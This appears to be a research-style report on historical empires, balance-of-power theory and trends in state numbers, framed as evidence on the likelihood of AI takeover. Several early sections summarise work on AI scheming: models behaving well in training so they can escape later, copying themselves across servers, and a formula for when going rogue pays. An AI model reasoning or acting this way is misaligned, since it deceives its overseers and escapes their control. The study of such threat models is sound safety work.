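# How rarely one actor has dominated the world, and what that implies for the odds of an AI takeover

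## What would count as one actor dominating the world?

No person, state or firm has ever ruled the whole world or freed itself from every rival, although several have dominated a region, an industry or a large share of humanity. Historians and international relations scholars have long studied how far such power can extend and what limits it. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently taken up the question, because some of them expect that an advanced AI system, or whoever controls one, could succeed where earlier contenders failed. Whether history is evidence against that expectation depends first on what counts as dominating the world.

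In this report, an actor dominates the world if it can impose its will on all others combined and no rival or coalition can undo its position. An actor that can beat each of its rivals individually, but not all of them at once, does not dominate the world.

Several lesser positions resemble world domination. A hegemon is the strongest state in a system, able to lead or coerce others but not necessarily to rule them. It may set the terms of trade and station troops abroad while dozens of other governments still raise their own taxes and armies. A state can also absorb every neighbour within reach and still face equals across a sea or a desert, as even the largest empires did. A firm with a monopoly can set the price of one product, but it is subject to the laws of states that can tax it, break it up or seize it.

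The usual name for the extreme case is a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition excludes rivals, so a world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. It sets few other limits, and a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom even allows a version with no ruler, in which one self-enforcing moral code spreads to everybody because the people who follow it favour others who do. All of these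 could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

A singleton therefore need not involve domination. If every country freely joined a world republic, there would be a singleton without any conquest. Some later writers use the word more narrowly. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* uses it to mean an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans, which is much closer to global dominance.

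Bostrom's other term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for an actor "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in a 2025 essay by the AI-risk researcher Joe Carlsmith on when an AI would seek power. A singleton may result from such an advantage. Bostrom's earlier note describes how an agency with a large enough lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on.

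An actor might hold such an advantage and never use it. Bostrom treats the ability to dominate and the willingness to do so as separate questions. The blogger pimpale disagrees in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, and counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor also has the plausible political will to use it. Pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept that outcome but a democracy would not, so the weapon would give a decisive advantage only to the terrorist group. The disagreement matters for reading history, because the record shows that nobody has ruled the world, but not whether anybody could have or would have been willing to. Historians can only argue about those questions, since they concern events that never happened.

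### Actor, share and duration

The number of cases, or near-misses, depends a good deal on who counts as the actor, how much power is enough and how long it must last.

How often one actor has dominated the world depends on what counts as an actor. If the actor must be one human with no helpers, the count is zero. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) notes that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans, such as soldiers who obey. If the actor can be a state, the candidates are the great empires and powers. If it can be an alliance, domination becomes easier with each added member, but it also makes less sense to call the members one actor. If it can be a species, there is already one clear success, because humans dominate every other animal on the planet.

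This choice is harder for AI because a developer can run a very large number of copies of one model, and it is not obvious whether these are one actor or many. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* splits decisive strategic advantage into four kinds. In the unilateral kind, a single AI agent could take over without help from any other AI. In the coordination kind, a set of AI agents is able to work together and would succeed by doing so. In the other two, humans would lose power if enough AI agents each sought it separately, within a short period in one version and a long period in the other. Carlsmith imagines one AI that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and another that later does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people fail to contain it, humans lose control even though the AIs never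 planned together and may be fighting each other.

In that last case, humanity has lost even though nobody has achieved global dominance. The record of single rulers and states failing to conquer the world is therefore most relevant to the unilateral kind of advantage. For the other kinds, a closer human comparison is a group, such as an army, that could jointly seize a country if its members chose to. For groups like this, Carlsmith suggests asking how much of our safety comes from their good motives and how much from other obstacles, and whether those obstacles would hold for AI too.

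People also disagree about how much power is enough. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) hosted an online discussion of Bostrom's book in which one claim was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter called diegocaleiro thought this far too demanding, since it might be enough to control a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to steal wealth faster than the world produces it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He argued that theft works only for an actor that is better at it than everyone else, and thought it much more likely that other people would confiscate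 a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with plundering the world.

One measured the power to produce and the other the power to coerce, and an actor can lead in one while trailing badly in the other. The power to destroy is different from both. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since the dominant actor may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A country whose missiles could ruin every other country does not govern any of them, and they can deter it if they could still strike back. The bar also changes over time, so a technology that would have let an actor dominate the world in the year 1000 might give it no advantage today.

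Bostrom doesn't say how many years a singleton must last, though he thinks one might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Requiring permanence would rule out every human case in advance, because no state has lasted forever, while requiring only one generation would let in more of the near-misses. The definition of global dominance given above falls between these standards. It requires that no rival or coalition could undo the actor's position, so a lead that others can wear away within a few years does not qualify. For AI, though, even a short period of control might be enough to do permanent harm, for example if an AI killed everyone and then broke down a year later.

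Whether any actor could have dominated the world in 1945 depends partly on whether a country counts as one actor. In the same 2014 discussion, the commenter Joshua Fox argued that the United States could have done it by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and quickly building more. Another participant doubted this, pointing out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. Grace found Fox's scenario plausible but added that any small group involved would have found it hard to take over the world that way.

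### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point. For example, an insurer might start with the accident rate for drivers of a new customer's age, then adjust it after learning more about him. The set of past cases that the forecaster judges comparable is the reference class. The insurer could instead have used drivers in the same city or owners of the same kind of car, and each class might give a different rate.

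The numerator for world domination is zero if one counts only actual world rulers. The denominator is harder to choose. Counting every state that ever existed gives a very long run of failures, but most states never tried to rule the world and had no means to, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about an actor that has both the means and the motive. Counting only the strongest state of each era, or only the serious bids for supremacy, gives a short run, and zero successes in ten attempts leaves far more room for a success on the next attempt than zero in ten thousand would. A hundred consecutive years in which the same power fails to conquer the world also shouldn't count as a hundred independent tests, because whatever stopped it in one year was probably still there the next.

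History can also be read as a trend, which may point the other way. Bostrom notes that human organisation has grown from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and extrapolates this towards a singleton. Someone who counts completed cases and someone who follows the trend can draw quite different expectations from the same history, because they disagree about whether the future will resemble past cases or continue the trend.

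### Why the question arises for AI

A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its developers intended. Here, an AI takeover means that one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Much of the worry about takeover concerns misaligned AIs that hide their aims until they are strong enough to act on them. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls it scheming when an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. In the most familiar version, the AI behaves well so that training doesn't change its goals before it can escape.

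Carlsmith describes the conditions that would have to hold for waiting like this to make sense. Two of them concern the odds of winning and how much there is to win.

The first is that an escape or takeover must be likely enough to succeed. Carlsmith compares the AI to a prisoner planning a breakout or a plotter planning a coup, for whom the security of the prison or the stability of the government affects whether planning is worth the trouble. He is describing incentives during training, long before any attempt. If a takeover would probably fail, a model has less reason to behave well now for the sake of a later chance, and more reason to pursue what it wants immediately, when developers may notice and correct it. An AI might also find it easy to copy itself to an outside server even if displacing humanity remains very hard, and some AIs might be content with escaping.

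The other condition is that a successful takeover must give the model's own values enough power. Carlsmith imagines a model in training at a second-tier lab that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. It could lie low and join in. But by then a great many AIs with different values would be competing for power, and this one might get a small share or nothing. An AI takeover could therefore succeed and still give most of the AIs that took part too little power to make joining worthwhile.

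How much these conditions restrain an AI depends on what it wants. Carlsmith's toy example is a model that values every additional paperclip equally and without limit. It can make a dozen paperclips now before its developers catch it, or wait for a small chance of a takeover that would let it make 10<sup>70</sup>. Waiting is the better choice for this model if the chance of success is above about one in 10<sup>69</sup>, and no historical record could bring the estimated odds that low. A model that mainly wants at least one paperclip would make the dozen now. So evidence that takeovers rarely succeed should matter a lot for AIs with modest or mixed aims, but hardly at all for AIs with unlimited aims.

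In the 2025 essay Carlsmith sets out the whole choice as a comparison between the AI's best rogue option and its best alternative. One can put it in a line. Let *p* be the chance of success, *S* and *F* the value to the AI of success and failure, *C* the cost to it of the steps along the way (including steps it would rather not take), and *N* the value of the best alternative. Going rogue is the better choice when

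*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *C* > *N*.

If an AI could take over the world very easily and by many different routes, most of these considerations stop mattering. *p* is close to 1, so failure hardly matters, and the AI can probably find a route it doesn't object to. Its choice then depends only on whether it prefers ruling the world to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk neglected the other terms because it assumed this situation. Without that assumption, we have to ask how large *p* is, and past attempts at domination are relevant to that question to the extent that AIs resemble the people who made them.

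Strictly, the AI bases its decision on its own estimate of *p*. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI attempting a takeover sees at least some realistic chance of success and is reasonably good at judging such chances. An AI that was bad at judging them might try and fail, as overconfident conquerors have, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

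## How much of the world has any empire held, and for how long?

The British Empire, the largest by land, covered about 26 percent of the world's land at its peak in 1920. The largest by population was probably Qing China, which ruled about 37 percent of humanity in 1800. Even these empires left most of the world's land and people outside their control. The table gives the five largest shares of land and of population, with the year of each estimate. The land shares exclude Antarctica.

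| Rank | Share of world land | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | British Empire, 26% (1920) | Qing dynasty, 37% (1800) |
| 2 | Mongol Empire, 18% (1309) | Northern Song dynasty, 33% (1100) |
| 3 | Russian Empire, 17% (1895) | Western Han dynasty, 32% (AD 1) |
| 4 | Qing dynasty, 11% (1790) | Mongol Empire, 31% (1290) |
| 5 | Spanish Empire, 10% (1810) | Roman Empire, 30% (AD 150) |

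Most of the land figures go back to Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who measured empires on the maps in historical atlases. He often used a planimeter, an instrument that gives the area of a shape when the user traces its outline. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), Taagepera counted the dry land an empire controlled, including tributary territory from the date it became continuously tributary. He told readers to expect errors of about 10 percent.

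For ancient empires the errors can be much larger. Taagepera's companion paper, *Size and Duration of Empires: Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.* (1978), puts Egypt at 1 million square kilometres in 1450 BC, give or take 300,000, depending on how much desert and how many one-campaign conquests are included. In *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (Book and Sword, 2020), the ancient historian Sean Manning added up the modern countries that once belonged to the Achaemenid (Persian) Empire and got 6.9 million square kilometres, a quarter more than the 5.5 million in Taagepera's lists. He also points out that the lists include a Median Empire of 2.8 million square kilometres, which most specialists now doubt ever existed. These errors don't change the records at the top of the table, since even Manning's larger Persia covered only about 5 percent of the world's land.

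The population shares are less certain. Guinness World Records' *Largest empire by percentage of world population* gives the record to the Achaemenids, with 49.4 million of the world's 112.4 million people in about 480 BC, or 44 percent. Another estimate puts their share at 12 percent. Manning, in Book and Sword's *The Population of the Achaemenid Empire*, recalls spending months hoping to estimate that population to within a factor of two or three, and responds to the Guinness figure with sarcasm. The true record might be higher than the Qing share, but even the Guinness figure is less than half of the world's population.

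### Why land, people and power give different rankings

The two rankings differ because some land is crowded and much is nearly empty. The Northern Song ruled a third of humanity on about 2 percent of the world's land. Random Lives' *What was the biggest state?* (2026) notes that Britain's territory was mostly Canada and Australia, while the vast majority of its subjects lived in India. The two account for half of the record British area, and by 1920 both Canada and Australia ran most of their own domestic affairs. The Mongol and Russian totals also include enormous stretches of thinly populated steppe.

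In *From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology*, a chapter of their book *More People, Fewer States*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) separate dense "people empires" from the "area empires" that nomads built once they had horses. They find that a people empire's share of world population tends to be roughly the square root of its share of world land. An empire with 4 percent of the land should have about 20 percent of the people, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Rome and Han China exceeded this, each with about 4 percent of the land and around 30 percent of the people.

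An empire's area and population are imperfect measures of its power. In 1978, Taagepera rated area a "very indirect" guide to political importance and population an indirect one, but judged that any attempt to measure the power of past empires directly would be "pure guessing". He chose area because he could measure it, and argued that it reflects power to some extent, since a large but powerless empire would not stay large for long.

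That argument holds better for crowded land than for empty land. The weakening Ottoman Empire lost rich and populous provinces in the Balkans, but offset much of the lost area by extending its formal rule deeper into the Sahara. Canada is now the second-largest country, but not the second-strongest military power. Population can mislead too. The Qing lost a war to Britain in 1842, only a few decades after ruling more than a third of humanity. The shares in the table therefore show how much of the world each empire would still have had to subdue, but not how close it came to global dominance.

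### How long large empires have lasted

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, counts an empire's duration as the time it spends above half of its stable maximum size. This avoids having to decide when a small kingdom became an empire or when a shrinking remnant stopped being one. Taagepera found a median duration of 130 years for 78 major polities that had run their full course. A polity is any independent political unit, from a tribe to an empire. Only 16 of the 78 lasted 300 years or more. The longest well-documented duration was about 700 years, for Iran under the Parthians and Sassanids.

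These durations show no trend over 5,000 years, even though the largest empires grew from less than half a million square kilometres to more than 35 million. Better roads, bureaucracies, ships and telegraphs evidently helped rulers hold more land, but not for longer. The 2024 book revised the figures without changing this conclusion. Its chapter *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* gives a typical duration of 180 years for the very largest empires, and 100 years when the sample also includes smaller major states.

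The two largest empires lasted no longer than average. Going by the areas in Taagepera's appendix, the Mongol Empire was above half of its peak size for about 85 years, from the mid-1220s until it split in 1310. The British Empire was above half of its peak size for about a century, from the 1840s to the 1940s.

How long an empire lasted also depends on what one counts as the same empire. Taagepera treats successive regimes on basically the same territory as one polity if the gap between them is less than 30 percent of the earlier one's duration, a threshold he calls rather arbitrary. Under this rule, tsarist Russia, the Soviet Union and the Russian Federation are one polity, and so are the Persian Empire under Darius and the same lands under Alexander, who conquered them. In ancient Egypt, foreign rulers called the Hyksos held the country for about 80 years from around 1650 BC. If one decides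 that they quickly became Egyptian, the Middle and New Empires on either side merge into a single empire of record length.

This rule tends to overstate how long one actor stays on top, because it counts an empire as continuing when a conqueror takes over the whole of it and keeps its borders, even though the ruler has changed. The median also has a smaller bias in the other direction, because it leaves out polities that still exist. One of them, Russia, had already spent 330 years above half of its maximum size by the mid-1990s.

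Empires that grew quickly also tended to shrink sooner. Taagepera measures growth by rise time, the number of years a polity takes to go from 20 to 80 percent of its maximum size. If *D* is the duration and *R* the rise time, both in years, the average relationship is roughly

*D* = 25 × √*R*.

A polity that rose in 16 years would on average last 100 years, and one that took 100 years to rise would last 250. So a polity that took four times as long to rise would last only twice as long. The correlation is weak, however, and half of the large polities lasted longer than the formula predicts. Taagepera also distrusts most of the very short rise times, partly because some of the fastest risers were older states with new rulers. The record gives some reason to expect that rapid conquests will be short-lived, but it would be a poor guide to any single case.

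### Has power become more dispersed?

Power has become more concentrated over the past 5,000 years, even though all five of the land empires in the table later broke up or lost territory and the number of states has risen over the past century. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People and Yet Fewer States*, estimate that the number of separate tribes and states has fallen from tens of thousands to a few hundred in that time, while world population grew from 10 million to 8 billion.

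A simple count gives a microstate the same weight as China. Taagepera therefore uses the effective number of polities, which is the number of equal-sized states that would give the same concentration as the real, unequal ones. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament. It is

*N* = *A*² / Σ*A*<sub>i</sub>²,

where *A* is the total amount of land or people and *A*<sub>i</sub> is the amount belonging to each polity. The symbol Σ means that one squares each polity's amount and adds up the results.

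In his example, four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the total. The squares of these shares are 2,025, 841, 441 and 25, which add up to 3,332. Dividing the square of the total, 100² = 10,000, by 3,332 gives 3.0, so the four unequal polities are about as concentrated as three equal ones. The smallest polity adds almost nothing to the sum. This helps historians, because records of small states are often missing and leaving them out hardly changes the result.

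The formula also loses information. Three nearly equal states with 34, 33 and 33 percent give an *N* of 3, but so do seven states with 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 percent, and only in the second case is one state bigger than all the others together. A falling *N* therefore shows that the world's land or people are becoming more concentrated, but not whether any one state is pulling away from the rest. But a state with more than half of the total always brings *N* below 4, so a value well above 4 rules out such a state.

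### The exponential model

Taagepera then asked whether *N* has followed a regular path. He had no theory that predicted a faster or slower fall, so he assumed a constant percentage rate, which gives the exponential curve *N* = *N*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>. *N*<sub>0</sub> is the value at a chosen date *t*<sub>0</sub>, and *k* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative here. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line.

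He also predicted how the number by area, *N*<sub>A</sub>, should relate to the number by population, *N*<sub>P</sub>. Large states tend to form where people already live, so population should be at least as concentrated as land, and *N*<sub>P</sub> should not exceed *N*<sub>A</sub>. *N*<sub>P</sub> also can't be below 1, which it would approach if nearly everyone lived in one fertile valley under one government. These two limits may be thousands of times apart, so the natural estimate of *N*<sub>P</sub> is their geometric mean, √(1 × *N*<sub>A</sub>) = √*N*<sub>A</sub>. Both numbers then reach 1 together, as they must if a single state ever takes in the whole world.

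This is really a guess halfway between two limits, but the data come quite close to it. With *t* as the year AD, the best-fitting curves are

*N*<sub>A</sub> = 1300e<sup>−0.0019*t*</sup> and *N*<sub>P</sub> = 31e<sup>−0.0008*t*</sup>.

At the start of the AD era, the fitted number by area is 1,300 and the fitted number by population is 31. The square root of the number by area is 36, slightly more than the number by population. At the fitted rates, the number by area halves about every 365 years and the number by population about every 870 years.

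Taagepera estimates that the effective number of polities, measured by area, was up to a million before the first states. This assumes that a typical group of ten people controlled about 100 square kilometres, and he accepts that the true number may have been ten times lower. By 1995 the number had fallen to 24. Measured by population, it fell from about a thousand to 15.

The fall by area came largely in steps, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and, less clearly, AD 1600. Taagepera connects these steps with advances in organisation and communication. In the earliest phase, a horseman could carry a message perhaps 100 kilometres in a day, and the largest empires reached about 650 kilometres from their centres, or roughly a week's ride. Persia doubled that reach with relay stations and with governors who had real power but could not easily become independent princes. Much later, the telegraph let a capital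 communicate with distant provinces almost at once. Between these steps, empires repeatedly collapsed and the effective number jumped back up. Just before the Mongol conquests, the largest empire was less than half the size of Persia seventeen centuries earlier.

The area curve accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the data, and the population curve for 68 percent. The high figure for area is unsurprising, because almost any long decline from around a million to 24 would lie fairly close to some exponential curve. Individual values differ from the curve by as much as a factor of ten.

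### What happened to population

The population data weaken the case for a continuing trend. *N*<sub>P</sub> fell until about AD 100 and, as Taagepera himself says, has been essentially stationary since. Its lowest values, about 5, occurred around AD 100 and after 1800.

The earlier low came when Rome and Han China were both near their height. Scheidel (2009), in *Rome and China*, estimates that the two empires held up to half of humanity. Their shares in the table, 30 and 32 percent, would alone give an effective number of about 5, whatever happened in the rest of the world. By this measure, the world has never been clearly more concentrated than it was 1,900 years ago.

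Since 1900 the number by population has risen to 15. The fitted curve gives about 6 for 1995, so humanity was more than twice as dispersed among states as the trend implied. This is partly because other populations have grown faster than China's. China had 21 percent of the world's people in 1995, its lowest share in at least 1,300 years.

The largest empires' share of the world's land kept growing into the twentieth century, but nearly all the growth in their share of the world's people came before the fall of Rome. For recent history, the population trend seems to be the better guide to whether power has been concentrating, which favors the view that it hasn't. Many of the later gains in land came from drawing borders around tundra, desert and forest, which added a lot to a state's area but little to its power.

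Economic output might be a closer measure of power than area or population. For 1975, Taagepera calculated an effective number of 10 by gross national product, compared with 21 by area and 14 by population. Output was thus more concentrated than land or people, though still far from being concentrated in a single state. He did not attempt the same calculation for earlier empires, whose output nobody can estimate with any confidence.

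### Extrapolating to a single world state

If the curves continued, they would reach 1, meaning that one state had absorbed the whole world. Taagepera's separate curves reach 1 around the years 3800 and 4300, and a joint version that keeps the square-root relationship exact does so around 4000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) repeats the exercise with newer data. Their *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024) uses another method, projecting the largest state's growing share until it reaches 100 percent.

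| What the projection follows | Taagepera, 1997 | Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number, by area | 3800 | 3700 |
| Effective number, by population | 4300 | 5000 |
| Largest state's share of land | not used | 4400 |
| Largest state's share of people | not used | 5300 |
| Combined | about 4000 | 4600 |

The dates are midpoints of very wide ranges. In the 1997 paper, a line drawn along the lowest values reaches 1 around 2600, so Taagepera thought even a brief world state highly unlikely before then. According to the 2024 book, one is highly unlikely much before 3000.

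A single world state, like Bostrom's singleton, could arise without domination, and Taagepera allows for a voluntary union. An actor strong enough to dictate to every other government might also leave them all in place as separate states, which would not change the effective number. The projections are therefore evidence about the size of states, and about domination only to the extent that size and domination have coincided.

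### The break-up after 1945 and the limits of one curve

In 1925, with the British Empire near its peak, the effective number by area was 9, its lowest ever. Britain held about a quarter of the world's land. If tiny states had shared the rest, the effective number would have been about 15, but Russia, France and the other large states brought it down to 9.

The colonial empires then broke up within a lifetime. According to Taagepera, British territory fell from 35.5 million square kilometres in 1920 to 9.5 million in 1950, 5 million in 1960 and 0.3 million in 1980. France still held 10.6 million in 1955 but had 0.7 million in 1962. The end of the Soviet Union removed another 5 million from Moscow's control and raised the effective number from 19 to 24.

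Taagepera doesn't think this overturns the long trend. On his graph, decolonisation since the 1940s is only a small upward kink, and he doubts fragmentation could go much further. Even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India, the effective number by area would stay below 30. For the world to become as fragmented as it was in 1500, the United States, Brazil, Australia, English-speaking Canada, Russian-speaking Russia and Han China would all have to break into several pieces.

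But the break-up of states since 1945 may have different causes from earlier ones. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed the 2024 book, wished it had discussed the norm of territorial integrity. Since 1945, states have generally stopped accepting that the winner of a war can keep the territory it took. Gleditsch notes that, apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since then, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. If he is right, the process that made states fewer and larger for 5,000 years has stopped, at least for now. But eighty years is a short part of that history, and the world has gone through longer periods of fragmentation before.

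Another, more general reason to distrust the projected dates is that the curve describes what happened without explaining it. Taagepera acknowledges that nobody has quantified the mechanism that would produce the curve. Without a quantified mechanism, we cannot tell whether the causes of the past decline will still operate in 500 years, let alone in 2,000.

Some earlier projections have failed or look likely to. An exponential curve fitted to the peak sizes of empires from 3000 BC to AD 100 would have the largest empires exceeding the world's total land area by 2200. Taagepera saw this in 1978 and switched to an S-shaped curve that levels off near the total, which gave the three largest states 75 percent of the land by the year 3000. In 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll gave a world state even odds by 2200, partly by assuming that there would always be at least one state as large as the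 Soviet Union. That assumption failed when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Other researchers have used much the same history to arrive at dates of 2300 and 3500 for a world state.

The projections by area also extrapolate from a kind of growth that has ended. Many record-breaking empires got their size by claiming land that hardly anyone lived on, such as the Mongol steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Apart from Antarctica, no such land is left to claim. Taagepera points out that any future record will require absorbing other states, by conquest or by agreement. That is probably much harder than claiming nearly empty land, and the historical curve combines both kinds of growth.

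Another problem is that Taagepera treats the whole world as one system throughout history, dividing each empire's area by the land area of the globe even for periods when people in the Americas, Australia and Eurasia had no contact. He defends this partly by arguing that a seriously wrong assumption would have spoiled the fit. Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues (2015), in *Uneven Political Development*, use his data on empires but call it "profoundly misleading" to claim that there has always been a single global system, so they compare regions separately. In 1500 the rulers of China had no opportunity to conquer Peru, so a better test of how far power could extend is how often one state came to control everything within its reach.

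A world with fewer states is not necessarily closer to being dominated by one. In Taagepera's account, the modern period stands out for its number of fairly large and stable states rather than for the size of the largest. Six of the fifteen largest polities in history existed in 1995: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. Several of them grew out of European empires, so when those empires broke up, most of the land passed to new states that were also very large.

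## How often has one state absorbed all its rivals in a region?

A single state has often dominated most of its region, but it has rarely absorbed every rival. The clearest case is China, where the state of Qin conquered the last of its six major rivals in 221 BC, after more than four centuries of war among independent states. Rome came close around the Mediterranean. Every attempt to do the same in Europe after 1500 failed. The record of other regions suggests that states unite against a would-be conqueror much less reliably than they did in Europe, though scholars of international relations long treated the European outcome as normal. An actor trying to rule the world may therefore be less likely to face united resistance than the European record alone would suggest.

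### Why threatened states should unite, and why they often don't

According to balance-of-power theory, states combine against any state that threatens to dominate them all. No government stands above them to protect the weak, so a state that conquers one neighbour may go on to conquer the rest. The others therefore have reason to arm, copy the strongest state's methods, and ally even with states they dislike. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who developed the best-known modern version of the theory, thought balances would form wherever there is no higher authority and states want to survive. He wrote that "in international politics, success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*). The political scientist Christopher Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" of modern history that the other great powers always balance against a hegemon, and the hegemon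 loses.

Alliances also have to form in time. Suppose the strongest state has 40 units of military strength and three others have 20 each. It can beat any one of them, but the three together have 60. If they wait until it has conquered one of them and gained all of that state's strength, it has 60 units and the remaining two have 40. If holding the conquered land takes as much strength as the land adds, each side has 40 and the remaining two still have a chance. The more strength each conquest adds, the earlier the alliance has to form.

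*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects several reasons why states may fail to unite against the strongest one. An alliance that stops the strongest state protects even those who contributed nothing, so each state would rather leave the fighting to others, especially if it is far from the threat. A weak neighbour may join the strongest state because resistance looks hopeless, and a stronger one may join for a share of the conquests. It may also be unclear which state is the real danger, and if several are ambitious, an alliance against one can make it easier for another to dominate. Copying the strongest state's methods is hard too, since reforms that strengthen a state usually take something away from powerful people inside it.

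Many theorists expect the rising cost of expansion to stop a conqueror even if no alliance does. Armies lose strength as they move away from home, and conquered people need garrisons and governors, so further expansion eventually costs more than it brings in. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Hui (2004) accepts that both obstacles are real but argues that rulers can weaken them. A ruler can break up alliances with bribes, and a well-run state can tax and conscript the people it conquers to help fight the next war.

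### What happened in seven regions

Scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe, and Kaufman and his co-editors wanted to know whether it holds for other places and periods. Their book's eight case studies, two of them about Rome, cover seven regional systems over 2,800 years. The editors class a system as dominated if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if some rivals survive.

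| Region | Years studied | Strongest state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria | Domination, until the Babylonians and Medes destroyed Assyria |
| Greece and Persia | 5th century BC | Persia | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| India | about 600–232 BC | Magadha, later the Maurya Empire | Domination of most of the subcontinent |
| China | 656–221 BC | Qin | Conquest of every major rival |
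| Mediterranean | from about 201 BC | Rome | Domination of the whole coast |
| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas, then Spain | Domination of large areas, by native empires and then by Spain |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China | Chinese leadership over states that mostly governed themselves |

In these cases, Kaufman and colleagues write, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They found no general tendency for systems of states to stay balanced. States did sometimes ally against the strongest one, but these efforts often came too late or collapsed.

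Seven regions are too few to give a reliable frequency, but the editors also tested the theory against a much larger set of historical systems. They concluded that balancing had played its expected role only about half of the time, according to a blogger's notes on the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008). By that estimate, domination was common but not normal. This is probably a better guide than the table, in which only the Greeks clearly held out. In *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) found that single polities rose to power over the others in every complex and hierarchical regional system. But they describe a sequence of such rises, so each leader eventually lost its place.

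Dominating a region is also much easier than absorbing it. Korea and Vietnam acknowledged China's superior rank for centuries while keeping their own kings, armies and taxes. The Maurya Empire dominated India but never ruled its far south. Of the seven systems, only China's ended with one state absorbing all the others.

Rome came closest to matching this, and its rise shows how balancing against one state can help another. In 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamon, two middling Greek states, were at war with Philip V of Macedon and asked Rome for help. Rome had just defeated Carthage and was already stronger than Macedon, but it was also further away, so it looked less dangerous. Kaufman and colleagues note that such a choice can be reasonable for each state and still remove the strongest obstacle to a future hegemon. Rome defeated Macedon in 197 BC and the Seleucid Empire, the largest of the Greek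 kingdoms, about seven years later. It destroyed Carthage and Corinth in 146 BC and annexed Egypt in 30 BC. By then it controlled the entire Mediterranean coast, directly or through client kings, and kept that control for more than four centuries. Beyond the coast it still had independent neighbours, including the German tribes and the Parthian Empire in Iran.

*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) challenged the study in the journal that had published a shorter version of it, and the study's authors replied. The study's broad definition of domination is open to dispute. If domination required the strongest state to control its rivals' armies and taxes, East Asia would count as a system of several independent states with one very large member.

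The cases also count against some versions of balance-of-power theory more than others. Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) and summarised his verdict in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009). He concluded that the evidence refutes the stronger versions, but that one could defend a weak version by giving up Waltz's predictions about how whole systems turn out. On the weak version, states often try to balance against a powerful rival but can't be relied on to succeed, so it gives much less reassurance that no single ruler will take over the world.

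### How Qin conquered China

For its first three centuries, the Chinese system behaved much as Waltz would have predicted. Chu, Jin, Wu, Wei and (twice) Qi each rose and tried to dominate, but failed because of alliances, overexpansion or internal conflict. Qin was a weak state on the western edge that mostly defended itself. Between 419 and 385 BC it lost a large strip of strategic land to Wei.

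Hui dates the change to 356 BC, when Qin began a series of reforms. Other states had pioneered most of them, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. It removed the nobility from government and set up prefectures, counties, townships and villages, through which the court could reach every household. It gave land to all registered men, then taxed away most of what they produced beyond subsistence. It also introduced universal conscription. Soldiers could earn land, honours and servants for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion or defeat.

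Qin then went on the attack. Before the reforms it had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers, or 7 percent. Between 356 and 221 BC it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. To conserve resources, it first took land close to home and then used each gain as a base for the next campaign.

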